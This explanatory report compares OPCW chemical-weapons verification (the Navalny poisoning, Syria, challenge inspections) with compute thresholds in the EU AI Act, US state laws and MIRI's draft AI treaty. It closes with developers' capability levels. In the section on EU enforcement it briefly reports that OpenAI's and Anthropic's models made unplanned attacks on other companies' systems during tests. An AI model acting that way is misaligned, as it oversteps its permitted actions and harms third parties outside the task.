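The demand for data is more reasonable. The joint statement contains no laboratory results and does not describe how the samples travelled from Russia to Europe. OPCW investigators prefer to collect samples themselves and place great weight on an unbroken record of who held them. The governments' claim has some outside support. Alexander Polupan, a doctor who treated Navalny in 2020, told the news site The Insider that the publicly reported symptoms match the known effects of epibatidine, which is consistent with poisoning but cannot prove it.

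The five governments informed the OPCW on the day of their announcement, and the organisation had no immediate comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November, Britain still told the OPCW's members that epibatidine had "highly likely" killed Navalny, and its statement, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, cited no OPCW finding. The public evidence is therefore the word of five governments that share a hostile view of Russia but employ capable laboratories, and it makes the poisoning probable. The case for Russian state responsibility rests mainly on Navalny's being in a Russian prison, which is strong circumstantial evidence if the laboratories are right.

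In *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*, the UK government announced sanctions against people it links to work on Novichoks and epibatidine. The European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians on 3 July, according to the Ukrainian investigative outlet Центр журналистских расследований, whose report *Евросоюз ввел санкции против шести россиян, причастных к смерти Навального* (2026) describes them as military scientists and researchers.

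### Why routine inspections did not catch these programmes

Each case fell outside routine inspection for a somewhat different reason. Chlorine contains no carbon, so a plant that makes only chlorine falls outside even the fourth level, which covers unscheduled organic chemicals. Governments could list it, and it seems to fit the guidelines for Schedule 3 about as well as phosgene does. But Schedule 3 declarations start at 30 tonnes of production a year. Even if inspectors audited every large chlorine plant, they would have no way to notice that an army had taken a few cylinders from a waterworks.

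Before June 2020, a research institute that made small amounts of Novichok had no Schedule 1 activity to declare. The same is still true of epibatidine. The fourth level would not cover either poison, because its thresholds start at tens of tonnes a year and an assassin needs very little. A government that plans a murder will not declare the laboratory in any case.

A complete list would not have solved this problem. Sarin has been on Schedule 1 from the beginning, yet Syrian forces used it at Ltamenah three years after the country's declared stockpile was destroyed. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that the government had either hidden some sarin or started making it again.

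How much Syria had left out of its declaration became clearer only after Assad fell in December 2024, despite eleven years of questions, visits and investigations. Syria had declared 26 sites, but a UN official told the Security Council that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Some of that information came from the programme's own staff. In August 2025, former regime experts told the OPCW about undeclared items at one location, and the Secretariat thought that some might qualify as chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2026). Conditions were not safe enough for inspectors to visit until early 2026. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions.

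### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to deal with hidden programmes through challenge inspections, which can reach any place in a suspected country. *Article IX* gives every state party the right to request one, and *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* contains the detailed rules.

Suppose one government suspects a military laboratory in another country. It sends the Executive Council and the Director-General a request with the site's location on a diagram with coordinates, the treaty provisions it believes the other state has broken, and the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

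The Council can stop the inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It has 12 hours to do so and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the requesting government nor the inspected one may take part in the decision. A suspected state therefore cannot block an inspection by keeping the Council divided.

Once the inspectors land, the following deadlines apply at an undeclared site:

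- Within 12 hours, the inspected state must begin recording all vehicles that leave the site.
- Within 24 hours, it must accept the perimeter in the request or propose another that encloses the whole of it.
- Within 36 hours, it must bring the team to the perimeter. Inspectors can then watch the exits and take air, soil and wastewater samples just outside.
- Within 108 hours, it must let them inside.

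Including the 12 hours' notice, the state may have five days between learning of the inspection and giving inspectors access. Inspectors are allowed to check vehicles as they leave, but not people or their private cars. These checks make it hard to move a production line unseen, but they are much less of an obstacle to someone carrying a small flask.

Inside the site, the inspectors and the state negotiate how much the inspectors see, and the state may use much the same managed-access measures as a company at a routine inspection. It must allow as much access as it can, and if it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to the accusation. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

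One of the permitted restrictions lets the inspected state limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of *scheduled* chemicals and their breakdown products. In 2018 a laboratory full of Novichok could have passed such an analysis, and a laboratory with epibatidine still could. The inspectors would have to rely on equipment, records and interviews, and on the state's duty to answer the suspicion in some other way. A gap in the schedules therefore weakens even an inspection procedure that was meant to work without them.

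Afterwards the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the costs.

### Why nobody has requested one

No state party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection between the treaty's entry into force in 1997 and November 2026. The United States has accused other members of cheating but has not used the procedure, and in February 2026 the five European governments wrote to the Director-General instead.

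The rules explain much of this reluctance. An accuser must name a particular site and share at least some of its evidence, which may reveal how it gathers intelligence. If the suspected state uses its five days to hide evidence, the inspectors may find nothing, and the state can present their report as proof of innocence. It can also retaliate with a request of its own. Challenge inspections are also poorly suited to cases in which investigators have a victim and a chemical but don't know where the chemical was made.

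*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the attack on Douma. They launched air strikes a week later instead, and the article questions their choice of one target. An inspection would have been the lawful course and would have tested the claims about that site. It would also have required inspectors to enter a war zone controlled by the government they suspected. Syria's later refusal to admit the Investigation and Identification Team suggests that it might have refused this inspection too. Even a refusal would have been useful, because it would have breached the treaty.

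Each time a serious case passes without a request for a challenge inspection, the next request looks more like an act of hostility, and a government that is hiding something has less reason to fear one.

States parties have relied on other procedures instead.

| Procedure | How it starts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | States parties put questions to another, which must answer within 10 days | 45 states questioned Russia in 2021 about the first poisoning of Navalny | The suspected state writes the answer |
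| Technical assistance visit | A state asks the OPCW to analyse evidence on its territory | Britain in 2018 and Germany in 2020 | It identifies the chemical, not the attacker |
| Fact-Finding Mission | The Director-General sends a team with Syria's agreement | Douma, 2018 | It may not name the attacker |
| Investigation and Identification Team | The team follows up cases in which the OPCW has found that someone used chemical weapons in Syria | Ltamenah, 2017 | Syria refused it access |
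| National investigation | A state collects the evidence and the OPCW reviews its methods | Ukraine, 2026 | The accuser runs the investigation |

The questions to Russia achieved little. Almost two months after the 45 states sent them, Britain was still pressing for answers at the Conference, where 55 states parties supported a joint statement on the poisoning, according to the *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2021).

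The Investigation and Identification Team has produced much more, but its creation split the organisation. According to CBW Events, states parties authorised it by a vote in June 2018 because several opposed giving the OPCW the power to assign blame. The next budget, which paid for the team's work, also failed to win consensus. The division put the OPCW under high levels of institutional stress, according to *Chemical and biological security threats*, a chapter in SIPRI's 2020 yearbook.

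Ukraine's investigation concerns riot control agents such as tear gas, which the Convention allows for policing but bans as a method of warfare. In a November 2026 report, Ukraine concluded that Russian forces use them on the battlefield. Britain says the OPCW's Secretariat has confirmed that the report's methods meet its standards, and wants the OPCW to independently identify those responsible. Britain has also asked Sudan's government, which is a party to the war there, to investigate allegations of chemical weapons use.

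### New poisons and artificial intelligence

The number of unlisted poisons may grow faster than governments can review them. In March 2026 a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how AI affects the treaty. It found that AI is already changing how chemists explore possible compounds and predict their properties, including toxicity. These tools could help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals, including future threats that the current schedules may not cover. Others could misuse them to design or modify toxic chemicals with less time and expertise.

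The group is also concerned about automated laboratories, which let people do chemical work remotely and with less hands-on skill. These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but companies increasingly sell the components. If weapons programmes need fewer specialists and less of their own equipment, the traditional signs of such programmes may become less reliable. The group recommends that the OPCW monitor these developments systematically, work with the developers of automated laboratories, and give states parties indicators that could reveal misuse of AI.

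Some of their proposals could reduce the inspectors' dependence on lists. AI models may help analysts interpret the complicated patterns that instruments produce from a sample. At routine inspections, by contrast, the software can be set to show only matches with a library of known chemicals. The group wants claims about what AI models can do checked independently before anyone relies on them. The OPCW is also building a network of laboratories to analyse toxins. The UK Foreign Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* supported the plan in October 2026, and the Council approved it unanimously. The network would help the OPCW test claims like the one about epibatidine for itself.

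The report describes a risk but does not estimate its size. Predicting by computer that a compound is toxic is far from making a weapon, and negotiators noted in the 1980s that armies could use few poisons. Murder with a few milligrams is less demanding, however, and two of the three cases in this section were assassination attempts.

### Can governments safely leave the lists incomplete?

Defenders of the treaty's design can point out that the ban covered all three chemicals from the start. Neither Syria nor Russia has argued that an unlisted poison is a lawful weapon, although Tarabrin's claim about toxins comes close. Costanzi and Koblentz call the general-purpose criterion a pillar of the treaty's resilience for this reason. An incomplete list also has advantages, since it keeps inspectors out of places where they would learn little and avoids publicizing poisons that might work as weapons.

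The objection is that a ban without inspection works only after someone has been hurt. Investigators then need samples, witnesses and access, and the suspected government may control all three. The OPCW took three years to name those responsible for the Ltamenah attacks and almost five for Douma. Navalny's supporters had to get samples out of Russia themselves. Even a firm finding may have few consequences. The website al-bab argues that the convention has no real enforcement mechanism because its drafters assumed that countries willing to join would also comply. This slightly overstates the problem, because states parties can suspend a member's rights and refer grave cases to the Security Council. But Russia can veto any binding measure there, and it protected Syria for years.

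A longer list would do less than both sides tend to claim. A government that wants to hide a weapons programme will do so even if the chemical is listed, as Syria did with sarin. But listing does change what an accuser has to prove. If inspectors find an unlisted poison in a laboratory, they must show that its owners intended to use it as a weapon or had more than any lawful purpose required. If they find an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, its presence may be a violation in itself, unless the laboratory qualifies for the exemption for less than 100 grams used in research or medicine. Listing also adds the chemical to the inspectors' library, so a restricted analysis can detect it.

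The benefit of listing a chemical is large for Novichoks, which have no known peaceful use. Leaving them off the schedules after Mirzayanov had published their structures was a mistake, and correcting it cost industry nothing. For chlorine the benefit is close to zero, because finding it in a waterworks doesn't show that anyone plans to use it as a weapon. Epibatidine falls between the two. Few laboratories have a reason to keep it, but the research exemption would probably cover most of those that do, along with any poisoner who worked in one.

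## Compute thresholds in AI laws and a draft treaty

Chemical inspectors start from a list of named substances. Lawmakers have no such list for AI, because every developer's models are different and new ones appear each month. The European Union, California and New York instead base a company's duties partly on how much compute is used to train a model. A draft treaty written by researchers would go further and ban training above a fixed amount of compute.

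### The two thresholds in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act's definition of these models contains no compute figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the law.

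As a rule, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each text fragment, so such a model would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion fragments.

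The 10²³ figure is only an indication. A model above it that only transcribes speech or enlarges images falls outside the rules, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and a model below it can fall inside if its abilities are broad enough. The Commission's draft had put the figure at 10²², which would have covered many more models. Even at 10²³ the category is large. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be.

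The second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most powerful general-purpose models and could spread widely through the EU's market or harm public health, safety or fundamental rights.

| Level | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (an indication only) | Keep technical documentation for regulators; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based abroad |
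| General-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption), or a decision by the Commission | All of the above, and also notify the Commission; test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from theft and intrusion |

The provider of a model with 100 billion parameters that takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train has only the first set of duties. If the developer doubles the parameters and keeps the data the same, training compute rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second set applies too.

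Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption doesn't apply at the upper level, where providers of open models have the same duties as providers of closed ones.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used for the original. For the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than most companies use to adapt a model. Even then, the company need only document its own changes and new training data.

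### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. A provider can learn this before training begins. *Recital 112*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, explains that developers plan large training runs carefully and set aside the computing resources in advance.

The 10²⁵ figure creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may contest. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider submit, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, the provider might show that the model performs well below the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it.

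The provider bears the burden of proof, and disputing the extra duties does not postpone them. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if it never reached 10²⁵ FLOP. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the amount of compute, test results, and the model's reach among businesses and other users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk, without disclosing trade secrets.

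Designation matters because some capable models fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a third of the EU figure, so the compute test did not require its provider to notify anyone. The Commission would have had to notice the model on its own, although it could have asked for the technical documentation that every general-purpose model above 10²³ FLOP normally needs.

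The Commission must also update the 10²⁵ figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". This lets it change the number without reopening the Act, much as the chemical convention's members can change a schedule without a full amendment. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes changes up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵.

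### EU enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's main powers are to run its own evaluations of a model, restrict the model's access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

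The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, first used its powers within a month, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

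OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models made unplanned attacks on other companies' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

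A request for documents is the mildest of these measures, so the events of autumn 2026 provide little evidence of how the stronger ones would work. They do show that the compute threshold has a limited role. It helps determine which companies have the heavier duties, but the AI Office asked about security and monitoring, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

### State laws in the United States

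California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer. A second test, based on revenue, determines which developers have the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two tests and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

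| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
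| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the developer can decide how much they do. The public can hold the developer to its written commitments, but the law doesn't require anyone independent to check whether it keeps them.

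The revenue test exempts universities and small firms, which could hardly afford to train such a model anyway. It can also miss a young company that has raised billions from investors but sold very little, even though low sales don't make a model trained above 10²⁶ operations any safer. The EU's compute presumption has no revenue test, and the chemical convention's thresholds depend on what a plant makes or uses, regardless of its owner's size.

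SB 53 has a less direct process than the AI Act for keeping its definitions up to date. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to enact them.

### The limits in the draft treaty

Early proposals for international tiers used much higher figures. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a four-level framework based on both compute and capability. The third level would apply at 10²⁶ FLOP or at signs that a model could cause major harm, and a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training. The fourth level would apply at 10²⁷ FLOP or at signs that a model could lead to human-level general intelligence. An international agency would then have to approve the plan and later certify a formal proof that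 the model met safety requirements.

The draft treaty sets its limit a thousand times lower than that fourth level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI warns that AI much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would postpone such "superintelligence", perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

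The draft treaty's first article is a general ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that ability in advance, so the draft adds numerical limits on training that inspectors can check. It treats any unauthorised training above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

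| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | Allowed with advance reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted, with no report or approval |

The separate limit on further training is mainly for models that exist before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot recall them, but governments could stop developers from making large improvements to them. A company that used 5 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt one of these models would break the treaty, but it would usually not become a provider under the EU guidelines.

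For a training run in the monitored range, a country must give the coalition's technical body all training code, supervised access to all data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site, and inspectors from either country can refuse approval. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the technical body can order a pause.

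Researchers at the same institute also contributed to an earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets the same compute limits but puts an international agency in charge of approving training runs. If the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days, the run counts as approved. A slow agency could therefore let a run through unexamined under this draft, whereas it would delay developers under the other version.

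Both versions permit exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. An exception can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. A very large model may have a narrow and harmless purpose, and exceptions help with this weakness of compute as a measure.

### The rule on chip clusters

Computing operations leave no physical residue for inspectors to measure, so the draft treaty controls the machines that perform them. Its unit of computing power is the Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres widely use for AI. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

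Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are linked by connections of more than 25 gigabits per second. This definition is meant to stop a developer from splitting a data centre into many small clusters on paper. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all covered clusters. They would also update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

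The cluster limit restricts how quickly a cluster can reach the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, the cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

Under the draft treaty, some training runs that require approval could take place on chips that no inspector monitors. In one year, an undeclared cluster of the maximum permitted size could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations, fifty times the amount that requires approval. Such a run would be illegal without approval. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because smaller clusters are harder to find and because they think training on that scale is probably low-risk with the methods of 2025. They would let the technical body lower the limit on undeclared clusters,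 perhaps to eight chips.

### How inspectors would verify the limits

Governments would first have to find the existing chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The treaty's limit of 16 is well below what governments can reliably detect from outside, so enforcing it on small clusters would depend on sales records, domestic police work and informants.

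New chips are easier to follow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared site. Treaty members would normally not sell chips to non-members, which would give non-members a reason to join.

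Inside a declared facility, the aim is to tell training apart from *inference*, the ordinary use of a finished model. The draft lists several methods:

- inspectors on site and tamper-proof cameras;
- measurements of power use, heat and network traffic;
- security features on the chips that report their use or switch them off;
- declarations of the work the chips have done, which inspectors check by running some of it again.

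Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between chips, since large-scale training needs chips to exchange far more data than most inference does. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must turn them off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the operator, as the OPCW's "uncertainty" finding does on a chemical company that cannot produce its records.

Some of the technology is unfinished. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip-security features that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. Until those features are ready, the system would depend on people with continuous access to the machines, which is much more intrusive than a four-day inspection of an ink factory.

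*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that other governments could use from outside a country that refuses access, and ways to defeat each one.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a country might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment and heat from a data centre | Build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water |
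| Energy monitoring | Unexplained power use, and a rough estimate of computing capacity | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of AI chips | Make chips locally or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites or training runs | Keep the project small and secret |

A government would find it hard to use all these evasions together. A secret project large enough to train an advanced model needs chips, power, money and staff, and a mistake with any of them could expose it. But inspectors can estimate only roughly from energy use how much computing a site does, and can learn little from it about whether the operator is training a new model or running an old one. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors inside a data centre would probably need chips that log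 their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

The treaty also provides for challenge inspections and cites the chemical convention as the model, but it reverses the convention's voting rule. A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. In the MIRI draft, the council must approve an inspection, its only initial members are the United States and China, and it generally acts by consensus. Together, these provisions seem to let either country block an inspection of itself, although each could still use its own intelligence. The book's version has a 15-member council that decides by majority, which makes an inspection harder to block but still requires a vote in favour.

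### Who could change the treaty's limits

Both drafts let the Director-General of the technical body change the training and cluster limits immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. Under the MIRI draft, extending the change requires approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Under the book's version, it requires a simple majority after at most 24 hours of seeking consensus.

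This is far faster than the chemical convention, whose members took 600 days to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar power for an international agency, which could lower its compute limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. Rapid changes could disrupt developers' work, because a lawful training run could become unlawful partway through. Vetoes also matter more for AI than for chemicals, because an outdated compute limit lets the training itself go ahead, whereas the ban on chemical weapons applies even to chemicals missing from the schedules.

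### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better model designs, training methods and data. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a result that first took compute *C* will need *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement, based on a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. That study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This interval corresponds to a yearly improvement of between about 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The sixfold rate used here as a fast case is slightly above that range.

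| Years later | Compute needed at 1.8-fold a year | At threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 9.5 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers two years later. By then, at the threefold rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. At the sixfold rate, it would need 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, not far above the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model.

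These figures are averages. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of progress at the threefold rate.

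The treaty has the same problem. Its ban begins at 100 times the amount of compute it leaves unrestricted. If efficiency triples each year, it improves 100-fold in about 4.2 years; if it grows sixfold each year, that takes 2.6 years. After that, anyone could match the performance of a banned model with an unmonitored run. Lowering the limits would help only for a while, because the permitted clusters would also have to keep shrinking, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

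For this reason the draft also bans research that makes AI training more efficient, including methods for training across many scattered or ordinary machines. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop the limits from eroding. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and informants. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper, whereas chips can be traced by their serial numbers and electricity use.

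Thresholds also become too low over time, because developers spend more on compute. In 2024 Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the most advanced models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The largest models then took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, so after two more years at that rate they would take between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶. A threshold that originally covered only the leading models would by then cover many ordinary ones.

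Whether the EU should raise or lower its figure therefore depends on the figure's purpose. If the aim is to identify the most advanced models of the day, the Commission should raise it as the leading models improve, but if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, the Commission should lower it as training needs less compute. The Act supports both readings. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that society may adapt to increasingly capable ones. But Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold, and those point towards a lower figure.

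### Compute spent after training

Another objection is that training compute leaves out the computing done after training, which now accounts for much of what makes models useful. A developer can have a finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. OpenAI's o-series models made this approach prominent in 2024. It can greatly improve performance on hard problems, but training compute stays the same because the model's parameters don't change.

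Answering a question takes tiny amounts of compute compared with a training run. By a common estimate, a model uses two operations per parameter for each fragment of text it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes a million fragments of reasoning about one problem therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its training took 30 million times as much. A user could use a hundred times the normal amount of compute on a question, and the increase would still be too small to matter for a training threshold.

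Additional training after the main run is a smaller problem, because a law can count it. The EU's 10²⁵ figure and California's 10²⁶ figure are both cumulative totals, and the treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ for later training. But a little well-chosen training can add a lot of ability. Under the EU's one-third rule, an outside company could make a model much better at one dangerous task and stay far below the amount of training that would make it a provider.

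Scher and colleagues see both trends as a danger to their proposed treaty. They believe it would work if governments adopted it soon, but that methods that rely less on large training runs could undermine it later. The treaty's controls apply mainly to training. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would be much more intrusive.

### The case for compute as a first filter

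Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training according to what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the model exists. A developer knows its compute budget months before there is a model to test, early enough for a regulator to ask for a safety plan or better security.

Compute is also easy to measure. Engineers with the same training records should arrive at similar totals, whereas testers may disagree about whether a model gives real help to a criminal. Because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, a compute threshold exempts almost every small company and university. A regulator that began with capability tests would have to examine hundreds of models to find the few that deserve attention.

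These advantages support using compute to decide which models to examine first, but give much less support to using it as the final measure of danger. The AI Act is closer to the first use because it allows both kinds of error to be corrected. A provider can rebut the presumption if its large model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is dangerous. Designation is the weaker remedy because companies have little reason to report small dangerous models, while they have a strong reason to show that a large model is harmless. Efficiency gains make small dangerous models more common every year, so the Act's effectiveness will depend increasingly on the Commission's ability to find and test models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

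The treaty cannot rely on later tests in the same way, because its purpose is to prevent certain models from being created. Its compute limit has to be low enough to allow for years of unexpected progress, so it would ban training runs smaller than those that produced many models already in use.

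## Capability levels in AI developers' safety frameworks

A regulator that wants to catch dangerous models below a compute threshold has to find out what those models can do. AI developers already test for this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a safety framework that sorts their models into capability levels and attaches stricter safeguards to the higher ones. According to *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), many leading developers published such frameworks to fulfil promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies themselves define the levels, run most of the tests and judge the results.

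### The levels for chemical and biological weapons

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rates each model separately on biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and the ability to improve AI, so a model can be Critical in one field and High in another. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

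The table's OpenAI entries come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with its model Astra. The Anthropic entries come from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, and from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which records a change in the policy's wording.

| Level | What puts a model there |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It can troubleshoot laboratory work about as well as a strong specialist, which is what OpenAI's tests for this level measure |
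| OpenAI, Critical | It can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a human |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic damage |
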